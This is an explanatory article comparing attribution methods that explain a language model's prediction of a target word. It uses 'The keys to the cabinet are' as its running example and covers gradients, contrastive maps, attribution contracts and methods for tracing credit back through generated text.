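# Comparing attribution methods for explaining a language model's use of a target word

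## Language models, target words and attribution maps

An attribution map is a way of explaining one prediction of a language model. It scores each word of a text by how much it contributed to the model's treatment of one chosen word, the target word, which is usually the word the model predicts next. Most maps are shown as heatmaps, where the shade behind each word represents its score. Researchers compute these scores with many methods, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same text and target word. It is then unclear which map, if any, shows what the model relied on.

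### How a language model arrives at a word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

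Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, and a token is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Words in other languages are split more often. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. An attribution map has one score per token, so a long word can have several scores that need to be combined.

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), describes the computation step by step. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) from a table learned in training. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. Simple designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The model works only with these numbers from then on, so any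 method that gives "keys" a single score must reduce several hundred numbers to one.

The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. For each token, a layer takes in one vector and outputs another of the same length. Part of the layer processes each token's vector separately. Another part, attention, moves information between tokens, so "keys" can affect the verb four words later only through attention in at least one layer.

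Attention works as follows. At each position the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. (The "key" here has nothing to do with the word "keys" in the example below.) The model compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and sum to 1. The output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

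output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value(j)

If the weight from "cabinet" back to "keys" is 0.4, the value vector of "keys" is multiplied by 0.4 before it is added to the sum. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer therefore has 144 sets of attention weights for a single sentence.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final token and multiplies it by one more matrix. The result is a single number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A second softmax turns logits into probabilities:

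P(word) = exp(logit of the word) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

The softmax denominator is the same for every word, so the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 4 makes one word about 55 times as probable as the other, whatever the other words' logits are.

The description so far applies to left-to-right models, the most common kind today. They block attention to later positions because predicting the next word would be trivial if the model had access to it. Masked models such as BERT instead fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", a masked model can use "on the table", so a map can give those words scores. A left-to-right model can use only the words before the gap. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that both kinds are generally good at choosing the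 right verb form, but that they do worse over long distances and their success varies with the particular nouns and verbs.

### The keys to the cabinet

The example used throughout, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). Cut off before the verb, the sentence tests whether the model continues with "are" or "is". Here "are" is the target word and "is" is the foil, the alternative that the model could have produced.

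In English, the verb agrees with the head of the subject, here "keys", regardless of any other nouns. But "cabinet" is singular and stands right next to the verb, so a model that agreed with the most recent noun would get the verb wrong. Linzen and colleagues call such a noun an agreement attractor; "distractor" is the plainer word. People make this mistake too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) notes that speakers who have to continue "the key to the cabinets" often say "are".

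In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested how strong this pull is in eleven fairly small transformers, using sentences of this form, such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, in bits. Correct verbs averaged 5.5 bits and wrong ones 11.3. The difference of 5.8 bits makes the correct form about 55 times as probable, which corresponds to the logit gap of 4 above.

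The distractor had a larger effect after singular subjects than after plural ones. After a singular subject, a plural distractor cut the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits. After a plural subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet", a singular distractor cut the penalty for the wrong verb by only about 0.35 bits. So "cabinet" probably pulls a typical model weakly towards "is". These figures are averages over models and sentences, and a particular model may behave differently on this sentence.

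A model that prefers "are" gets this sentence right, but it may have used a shortcut. The rule "agree with the first noun" also gives "are", though it fails after "The keys that the cabinet", where the next verb belongs to "cabinet" and has to be singular. Shortcuts can be accurate on most sentences. Linzen and colleagues trained a network (an LSTM, an older design) on only the nouns of each sentence, and it still got the verb's number right about 95 percent of the time on text from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was a distractor, the version restricted to common nouns made 46 percent errors, little better than chance, while the same type of network with access to all the words made 5 to 7 percent. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that present-day models use specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general agreement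 rule. You can't tell from accuracy figures alone which cue decided a given sentence, and attribution maps are meant to show this. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) examined nearly the same sentence, with the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the table".

### Gradients

Many of the methods rely on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. For the function y = x², the rate at x = 3 is 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises y by about 0.06. At x = 0 the rate is zero, so a tiny change in x barely changes y. The rate depends on the point where it is measured and can be quite different a short distance away.

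When a language model reads five tokens, each with an embedding of 512 numbers, the logit of "are" depends on 2,560 input numbers. Its gradient is a list of 2,560 rates of change, one for each input number. Software computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, much as it does during training. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, says that a token is important if changing it would change the output a lot. A gradient, however, describes the effect of tiny changes to the embedding of "keys". A slightly changed embedding no longer belongs to any word, and replacing "keys" with "key" is a much bigger change.

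### Reading a map

Suppose that a method has produced a map for "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". It might look like this, with invented scores:

| Token | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| The | +0.1 | almost white |
| keys | +3.4 | deep red |
| to | +0.2 | almost white |
| the | 0.0 | white |
| cabinet | −0.5 | pale blue |

The colours follow *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which prints tokens that raise the target word's probability in red, tokens that lower it in blue and tokens with little influence in white. Other papers use different colours, so readers need the legend to interpret a map. In this map, "keys" makes the model more likely to predict "are", and "cabinet" makes it more likely to predict "is".

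A negative score means that a word influenced the model against the target word, as "cabinet" did here, whereas unimportant words have scores near zero. Some methods report only the size of the influence, so their maps would show "cabinet" as mildly important without indicating whether it supported or opposed the target word. The scores also depend on the explained score, which is the quantity that the map divides among the words. Here it is the lead of "are" over "is", but it could have been the logit of "are" alone.

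### Faithfulness and plausibility

The invented map looks right, but that doesn't establish that it is right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model relied on. If the model produced "are" because of an incidental detail in the wording, a faithful map highlights that detail, even if the result looks odd.

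Plausibility is how reasonable a map looks to a person. A map with "keys" in deep red is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, even if the model did not use "keys".

Jacovi and Goldberg regard confusing a convincing explanation with a faithful one as dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning the model didn't use, which may be worse than having no explanation.

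Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a map, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the map. Testing whether people make better decisions with the maps does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though no map explained how the model worked.

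Checking a map against the grammar raises a related problem. When a model wrongly answers "is", a faithful map may well give its highest score to "cabinet". A grader who expected "keys" would mark the map down for not matching English grammar, even though it is supposed to be evidence about the model.

No map is likely to be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a large computation loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes both the distinction and the idea of degrees of faithfulness from their 2020 paper.

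### What the maps are for, and the families of methods

The most direct use of attribution maps is debugging. The Bau Lab page gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If "cabinets" has a high score in the map, the model probably made the verb agree with the wrong noun, and its maintainers know where to start.

Maps can also show when a model reaches an acceptable answer by relying on a bad cue. When a model translates "The doctor asked the nurse to help" into Italian, it has to choose grammatical genders that the English leaves open, and a map can show whether the choice depended on the words "doctor" and "nurse". Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report in *Jacobian Scopes* that their maps revealed implicit political biases in language models' predictions.

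Invented facts are harder to explain with an attribution map. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one would expect "France" to have a high score for "Paris". If a model named the wrong city and "France" scored close to zero, the form of the prompt alone may have led the model to name a city. But a map divides credit only among the words of the prompt, and what the model learned in training is stored in its parameters. A map can therefore show which words triggered a false statement, but not where the falsehood came from.

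*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which determines how a prediction would change if someone intervened on the input. Most attribution methods do not compute this change. A high score for "keys" is therefore a reason to test the sentence with "key" and see how the prediction changes, but the score does not replace that test.

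*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) covers the main families of attribution methods used on large language models. Perturbation methods alter the input or the attention and measure the effect. Gradient methods include input times gradient and integrated gradients. Attention-gradient methods combine attention weights with gradients, while simpler methods use the attention weights alone. Relevance propagation passes a score backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Sarpong and Commey add a family based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players.

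These families often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to the methods' mathematical choices, which users rarely see, such as which input counts as "no information".

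## What question a map for one word answers

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. Two maps of the same sentence can differ because one explains the logit of "are" and the other explains its lead over "is", or because only one includes scores for words the model wrote. Anyone who compares two maps, or checks one for faithfulness, first needs to know what each map explains.

### What "using" a word can mean

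When people ask how a model used a word, they usually mean why it predicted that word. For example, if the input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the predicted word is "are", the map divides some score for "are", such as its logit, among the five input tokens. "Are" gets no share of that score because it is not yet in the input.

The question can also be why a model would fill a gap with the word. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the tokens eligible to receive attribution then include "on the table", which comes after the gap. Diffusion language models, which often start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps, allow further questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example prompt "The capital of France is". One can ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", or at which step the model settled on Paris rather than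 another capital. A map that answers the second question scores steps instead of words.

A third possibility is that the word is already in the text, and the question is how its context shaped the model's internal vector for it. In "The river had flooded its bank", the vector for "bank" probably differs from the one in a sentence about loans, and "river" is the likely reason. But the vector contains hundreds of numbers, and an attribution method needs a single number to explain. Someone has to choose it. To study word senses, one could use

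s = h · (r − m)

where h is the vector for "bank" at some layer, r is the average vector for "bank" in sentences about rivers, and m is the average in sentences about money. A positive score for "river" then means that it moved "bank" towards the waterside sense. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, place word vectors on axes between opposed senses. They did this to make the vectors readable, but a position on such an axis would also serve as the explained score of a map.

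Other choices measure how much the vector changed and ignore the direction of the change. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer and compares another token's output vector before and after. The queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same, whereas deleting the token from the input would change them too. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies Value Zeroing to target words and uses cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) instead uses gradients to give each input token a share, between 0 and 1, of a word's vector. With any of these measures, "river" could score high without the map showing which sense of "bank" it favoured. The choice of layer also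 matters, because "bank" has a different vector at each layer.

### Words that consist of several tokens

Suppose that a model's vocabulary splits "cabinets" into "cabin" and "ets". The model predicts the two tokens one after the other, and the log-probability of the word is the sum of two terms:

log P(cabinets) = log P(cabin | text) + log P(ets | text, cabin)

A map of this sum explains the whole word. Nguyen uses the same sum for longer stretches of text. Logits do not add up this way, because each step has its own softmax denominator. When the model predicts "ets", "cabin" is already in the input and will probably receive much of the credit. Making "cabin" ineligible for credit keeps the map about the surrounding text.

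When an input word is split into several tokens, their scores can be combined in more than one way. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds them, which suits its scores because they are signed shares of a fixed total. But sums tend to favour long words and sentences, and averages can hide one important token among several unimportant ones. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) divides the sum by the square root of the number of tokens. Four tokens scoring 0.5 each then get a combined score of 1.0, compared with a sum of 2.0 and an average of 0.5. A one-token word scoring 0.8 would rank above them only under averaging.

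### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a model that writes text have no fixed meaning until someone states five choices. Together these make up what Nguyen calls an attribution contract. For the running example, the contract could be:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | The logit of "are" |
| What stays fixed | Nothing |
| Output | The next word, "are" |
| Generation process | Left to right, one token at a time |
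| Eligible features | The five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" |

A fixed token keeps its real value in the model's input, and the attribution method gives it no score.

The choices matter more once the model has written part of its answer. In Nguyen's example, a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." and the model writes "Le chien est noir." When it predicts "noir", its input contains both the prompt and "Le chien est". If all tokens in the input are eligible, most of the attribution for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", a phrase that makes an adjective likely. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the attribution concentrates on "black". Nguyen also computes a map for the whole French sentence, again with only the prompt eligible. All three maps use the same model, text and attribution method.

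Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. Suppose a model summarises a document and invents a fact. A map for the invented word puts most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The map only shows what helped the model predict that word, given everything before it, so the document may still have played a part. Finding out which passage contributed requires keeping the earlier words of the summary fixed and scoring only the document. The first map might be a reason to change how the model generates text, while the second might reveal a misleading passage.

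To measure how much the choices matter, Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. Nguyen computed all the maps with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real input. The reference input was all-zero embeddings, and the explained score was the logit of each generated token.

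When every token was eligible, 29 percent of the attribution, ignoring signs, was on the model's own earlier words, 25 percent was on the question, and 10 percent was on the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The remaining 36 percent was on the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it on the token that marks the start of the text. That token attracts a lot of attention in many models although it has no content.

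Nguyen then kept the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top fives overlapped by 56 percent on average. The ranking changed because fixing the generated words changes the points at which the method measures the prompt's gradients. In the original maps, the generated words and the prompt both start as zeros and approach their real values together. When the generated words are fixed, they have their real values from the start. Input times gradient uses only the gradient at the real input, so it would give the prompt tokens the same scores either way.

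### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

Changing the explained score also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. Nguyen compared maps for the same word's logit, log-probability and probability. The rank correlation between maps was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The maps differ because attribution depends on the scores' gradients, which differ even though all three scores put the candidates for the next word in the same order.

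Write z(w) for the logit of word w. The log-probability of "are" is

log P(are) = z(are) − log of the sum over w of exp z(w)

and its gradient, written with the symbol ∇, is

∇ log P(are) = ∇z(are) − sum over w of P(w) ∇z(w)

The last term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by probability. Suppose for simplicity that "are" and "is" are the only possible words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that "cabinet" contributes 3.0 to the logit of "are" and 3.5 to that of "is", because a verb often follows a noun, while "keys" contributes 2.1 and −1.3. In a map for the logit of "are", "cabinet" comes first. For the log-probability, the scores are:

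cabinet: 3.0 − (0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 3.5) = −0.05

keys: 2.1 − (0.9 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 1.3) = 0.34

The order reverses, and "cabinet" now counts slightly against "are". It raises both logits, but it raises the one for "is" a little more, and that difference affects the probabilities.

For the probability itself, the gradient is

∇P(are) = P(are) × ∇ log P(are)

Nguyen says this rescaling causes the different ranking. But at any single point, it multiplies every token's score by the same number, so their order doesn't change. It reorders tokens in integrated gradients because P(are) varies along the path. Near the reference input, P(are) may be close to zero, so a token with most of its influence there gets a very low score in the probability map, even if it has the highest score for log-probability.

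The formulas hold for any model of this kind, but the size of the effects may differ in other settings. For these comparisons, Nguyen used a single attribution method, 120 questions with short answers, and one fairly small model. Nguyen's completeness tests show that integrated gradients is inaccurate on that model, so some of the reordering may be numerical error. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, an interpretability company, but presents the paper's views as personal.

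### Why this word rather than that one

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the gradient of the log-probability has another form:

∇ log P(are) = sum over w of P(w) × [∇z(are) − ∇z(w)]

So a map for the log-probability compares "are" with every word in the vocabulary at once, giving likely words more weight. That mixes several questions, such as why the model predicted a verb, why a plural one and why the present tense. Contrastive attribution uses a single comparison. Yin and Neubig take the target word's score minus the foil's score as the explained score, and apply this to three existing methods. For input times gradient, the score of token i with embedding x(i) becomes

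score(i) = x(i) · [∇z(are) − ∇z(is)]

where the gradients are those with respect to x(i). This is the same as making one map for "are" and another for "is", then subtracting. The map of "The keys to the cabinet" shown earlier could come from these invented figures:

| Token | For "are" | For "is" | "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| keys | +2.1 | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| to | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
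| the | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| cabinet | +3.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |

In the map for "are" alone, "cabinet" has the highest score. Yin and Neubig found that ordinary maps often give high scores to the token just before the prediction, which strongly influences what kind of word can follow. Subtracting the scores for "is" removes what the two verbs have in common and leaves "keys" with by far the highest score. The subtraction also cancels the softmax denominator, so logits and log-probabilities give identical contrastive maps, but the difference between two probabilities gives a different map.

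Yin and Neubig's version of erasure replaces a token's embedding with zeros and measures how much the target word's lead falls. If the lead drops from 4.0 to 0.6 without "keys", "keys" has a score of 3.4. Their version of the gradient norm takes the size of the difference between the two gradients, so its scores have no sign.

The map depends on the foil. For "Can you stop the dog from", Yin and Neubig's map for "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", while the map for "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop". Likewise, a map for "are" rather than "were" would reflect tense, and "keys" might score close to zero. The choice of foil may matter less within a grammatical class. When Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by their maps, singular verbs tended to be grouped together if the target was a plural verb.

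To test whether contrastive maps find the right evidence, Yin and Neubig used sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection that contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical English. They wrote rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as the subject of a verb, and computed maps for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. One of their measures, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the marked word always has the top score and 0.5 if it always comes second. The sentences most like "The keys to the cabinet" have a distractor between the subject and the verb, such as "lights" in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". On these sentences, adding a foil raised the mean reciprocal rank of input times gradient for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.63. Random scores gave 0.49, so the ordinary map did worse than chance.

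Contrastive maps did better overall, and the gain was usually larger when the marked word was further from the target, but they sometimes did worse when the two were adjacent. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice", and adding the foil cut the figure for GPT-2 from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary map's success there is weak evidence in its favour, because a method that always picked the previous word would do just as well. Like any check against English grammar, the test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

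Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The 20 word pairs included "is" and "are". The model was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the correct word did not help. Over 4,000 judgements, the students were right 61.4 percent of the time without a map. Adding a foil raised accuracy from 64.0 to 65.6 percent for input times gradient and from 63.1 to 64.6 percent for erasure. The p-value for this improvement was 0.050, at the usual threshold. For erasure, the share of maps that the students called useful rose from 47 to 65 percent, so contrastive maps seem to have improved the students' impressions more than their predictions.

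### Explaining the whole distribution, or the model's confidence

Sometimes there is no obvious target word. A translator has many acceptable ways to begin a sentence, and explaining one of them may miss what matters. Liu and colleagues developed Jacobian Scopes partly for such cases. Their methods start from the model's final vector y, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. For each input token t, the Jacobian J(t) is a table of rates that shows how every number in y responds to every number in the token's embedding. Computing the full table takes one backward pass for each number in y. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a direction v in advance and measuring only the movement of y along it:

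influence(t) = length of v · J(t)

This takes a single backward pass for all tokens, and the choice of v determines what the map explains.

Semantic Scope uses the target word's row of the output matrix, so it explains that word's logit. Liu and colleagues used it to trace a small Llama model's prediction of "liberal" for a person to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". If it instead used the row for "are" minus the row for "is", it would match Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient norm, except that the two methods measure length differently.

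Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution. Changes in the distribution can be measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When the input is unchanged, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, just as y = x² is flat at x = 0. The gradient is therefore uninformative, so Liu and colleagues use the curvature instead. They find the direction in which a small movement of the final vector changes the distribution most, and use that as v. If "are" and "is" were the only words with any real probability, this direction would be the difference between their two rows, and Fisher Scope would give a contrastive map without signs.

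Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence, which it measures by the length of the final vector. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction doubles every gap between logits. A gap of 2, which makes one word about 7 times as probable as another, becomes a gap of 4, which makes it about 55 times as probable. Liu and colleagues recommend this scope for tasks such as continuing a series of numbers, where it shows which earlier values made the forecast more or less certain.

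Methods that don't target a particular word can still find the tokens it depends on. When Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens and measured the drop in the correct word's log-probability, Fisher and Temperature Scopes matched or beat methods aimed at that word in most settings. The best scope significantly beat the best rival in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the margins were small, and the comparison slightly favours the scopes because it took the best of three scopes but only two established methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on. But the scopes' scores are unsigned, so separating tokens that support the word from those that oppose it still takes another method.

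### Passing credit back through generated words

Keeping the generated words fixed avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it leaves out the prompt's indirect effect through those words. In the translation example, the prompt affected "noir" partly by leading the model to write "Le chien est", but the scores cover only what the prompt contributed with those words already in place.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) includes this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. CAGE first computes an ordinary map for every generated token, giving scores to both the prompt and the earlier generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each map to sum to 1. It then passes the credit on each generated token back to the tokens that led to it, until all the credit is on the prompt.

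Suppose that "noir" gives 0.5 of its credit to "black", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to "chien", and that "chien" gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "black". Passing back the credit of "chien" produces:

black: 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54

dog: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46

If the matrix A holds all the rescaled maps, the totals are A + A² + A³ + …, where each term covers routes that pass through one more generated word than the term before. This sum equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can find all the totals at once.

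Walker and Ewetz describe this as a simplified model of how influence spreads, and the simplification loses information. CAGE discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a word worked against the output. It also does not track why an intermediate word mattered. "Chien" affects "noir" partly through its gender, since a feminine noun would require "noire", but CAGE passes on the credit for "chien" in the same proportions whatever the reason.

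Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit, which assumes that a model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need. CAGE scored higher than the usual approach, which adds up direct credit, in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. The gains were large for methods that remove sentences, for example from 0.19 to 0.44 on Qwen 3 4B, but two of the four models scored slightly worse with integrated gradients. CAGE also did better in all the removal tests they report for these problems. It has no advantage for a single word directly after the prompt, because there is no earlier output from which to pass credit back.

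Reasoning models make the problem worse because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B find several facts in a long text, then attributed its answers with a relevance propagation method. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution that went to the reasoning rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. The share of key input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent.

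FlashTrace first speeds up the calculation. In an attention head, the contribution of source token j to position i is an attention weight multiplied by a vector that depends only on j. To explain a span of text, FlashTrace adds up the weights and computes each vector once, instead of recomputing it for every token in the span. For a span of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

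FlashTrace then works backwards in hops. The first hop attributes the answer to the input and the reasoning. The next hop attributes the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they just received, and adds the result to the input's scores, scaled by the share of credit still on the reasoning. If 10 percent of the credit reaches the input directly and 40 percent of the rest reaches it in the next hop, the input ends up with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The remaining 54 percent stays on the reasoning unless there are more hops. Pan and colleagues used one additional hop in their main experiments. On a task that required following a variable through two assignments, FlashTrace ranked 70 percent of the key tokens in the top tenth, compared with 21 percent for the best competing method. On some simpler retrieval tasks, it was no better than older methods.

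Pan and colleagues note that their scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the explained text, not its causal effect. The calculation compares internal vectors and does not use the logit of any particular word. FlashTrace therefore cannot separate the evidence for "are" from the evidence for "is", and its maps are more like those that explain how context shapes a word's vector.

DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, explains a probability. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens, giving them positive or negative scores that add up to the total change. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks in one removal test, and found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the facts planted in long texts. But DeltaTrace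 keeps the wording of the reasoning fixed. If a prompt token mattered only because it led the model to write certain reasoning, DeltaTrace counts that effect only when the reasoning is part of the text being explained.

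## Gradients with respect to the input words

With the explained score and the eligible tokens settled, the cheapest way to get a map is to measure how the score responds to small changes in each token's embedding. For "The keys to the cabinet", the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the five tokens.
2. Pick the explained score, here the lead of "are" over "is".
3. Run a backward pass from that score to the embeddings, which gives each token a gradient vector.
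4. Reduce each token's vector to a single number.

The fourth step looks like a technicality, but it can change which word comes first.

### From a vector to a score

The gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient vector. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Input times gradient instead takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

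The embedding appears in this formula because of a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line:

f(x + change) ≈ f(x) + gradient · change

To estimate what happens without token i, set its embedding x(i) to zero and leave the others alone. The change is then −x(i), so

f(x) − f(x without i) ≈ g(i) · x(i)

where g(i) is the token's gradient vector. Input times gradient is therefore an estimate of the erasure score that Yin and Neubig compute. Erasure needs another run of the model for every token, whereas one backward pass gives the estimates for all of them.

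The estimate is exact if the function is linear. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the lead of "are" is

f = 2k₁ − k₂ + c₁ − c₂ + 0.5

with "keys" = (k₁, k₂) = (1, −1) and "cabinet" = (c₁, c₂) = (2, 3). The lead is then 2.5. The gradient for "keys" is (2, −1), so its score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. Setting "keys" to zero lowers the lead from 2.5 to −0.5, a drop of exactly 3. "Cabinet" scores 1 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −1, and the lead rises by 1 without it. The two scores sum to 2, which is the lead minus the constant 0.5.

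Other reductions of the same vectors give different maps:

| Reduction | keys | cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean of the products | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| L2 norm of the products | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Both gradient norms are unsigned, so they don't show that "cabinet" makes "are" less likely. Compared with the L1 norm, the L2 norm also gives higher scores to vectors with a few large entries. For example, (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same L1 norm, but their L2 norms are 3 and about 2.1.

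The dot product keeps the sign, but positive and negative products can cancel. The mean behaves the same way and ranks the tokens in the same order, because it is the dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions. For "cabinet", the products 2 and −3 nearly cancel in the dot product, while the L2 norm counts both and ranks "cabinet" first. The dot product is the better summary if the two effects offset each other in the model, but if the individual products are mostly noise, their sum can be close to arbitrary.

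Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, showed how much the choice between the mean and the L2 norm can matter. They used mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual encoder models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To test faithfulness, they compared the map of an English input with the maps of its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, reasoning that a faithful method should give similar maps for similar inputs. For input times gradient, the average rank correlation between the scores of matching words was only 0.06 using the mean of the products, but 0.72 using their L2 norm, the highest of any method.

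That result is weaker support for the L2 norm than it seems, because a method that scored words by the size of their internal activations, ignoring the model's prediction, reached 0.70. A map can evidently be consistent across translations without explaining the prediction. When Zaman and Belinkov removed the highest-scored words instead, the predicted class's probability dropped by an average of 0.31 with the L2 norm and 0.29 with the mean. They blame the small gap on the unnatural inputs that removal creates. Both tests used encoders for classification, so the results may not carry over to a left-to-right model's prediction of the next word.

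### What one gradient misses

The gradient can be close to zero even for an important word if the score being explained has levelled off at the real input. This problem is called saturation. Integrated gradients was designed to address it, and some attention-gradient methods add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes.

Input times gradient can also give scores that don't sum to the output when a function multiplies its inputs. For the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24, and each input gets a score of 24. Each score correctly measures the effect of setting that input alone to zero, which removes the whole 24. But the scores sum to 72, so they can't be shares of the output. Transformers contain many products, such as attention weights multiplied by value vectors.

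Gradients in deep networks can also be noisy, changing sharply between nearly identical inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this noise by making many copies of the input, adding small random numbers to each, and averaging their gradients. With 20 copies, this takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. The method comes from image classification, where it was attractive because the maps looked more coherent, which is a judgment about plausibility.

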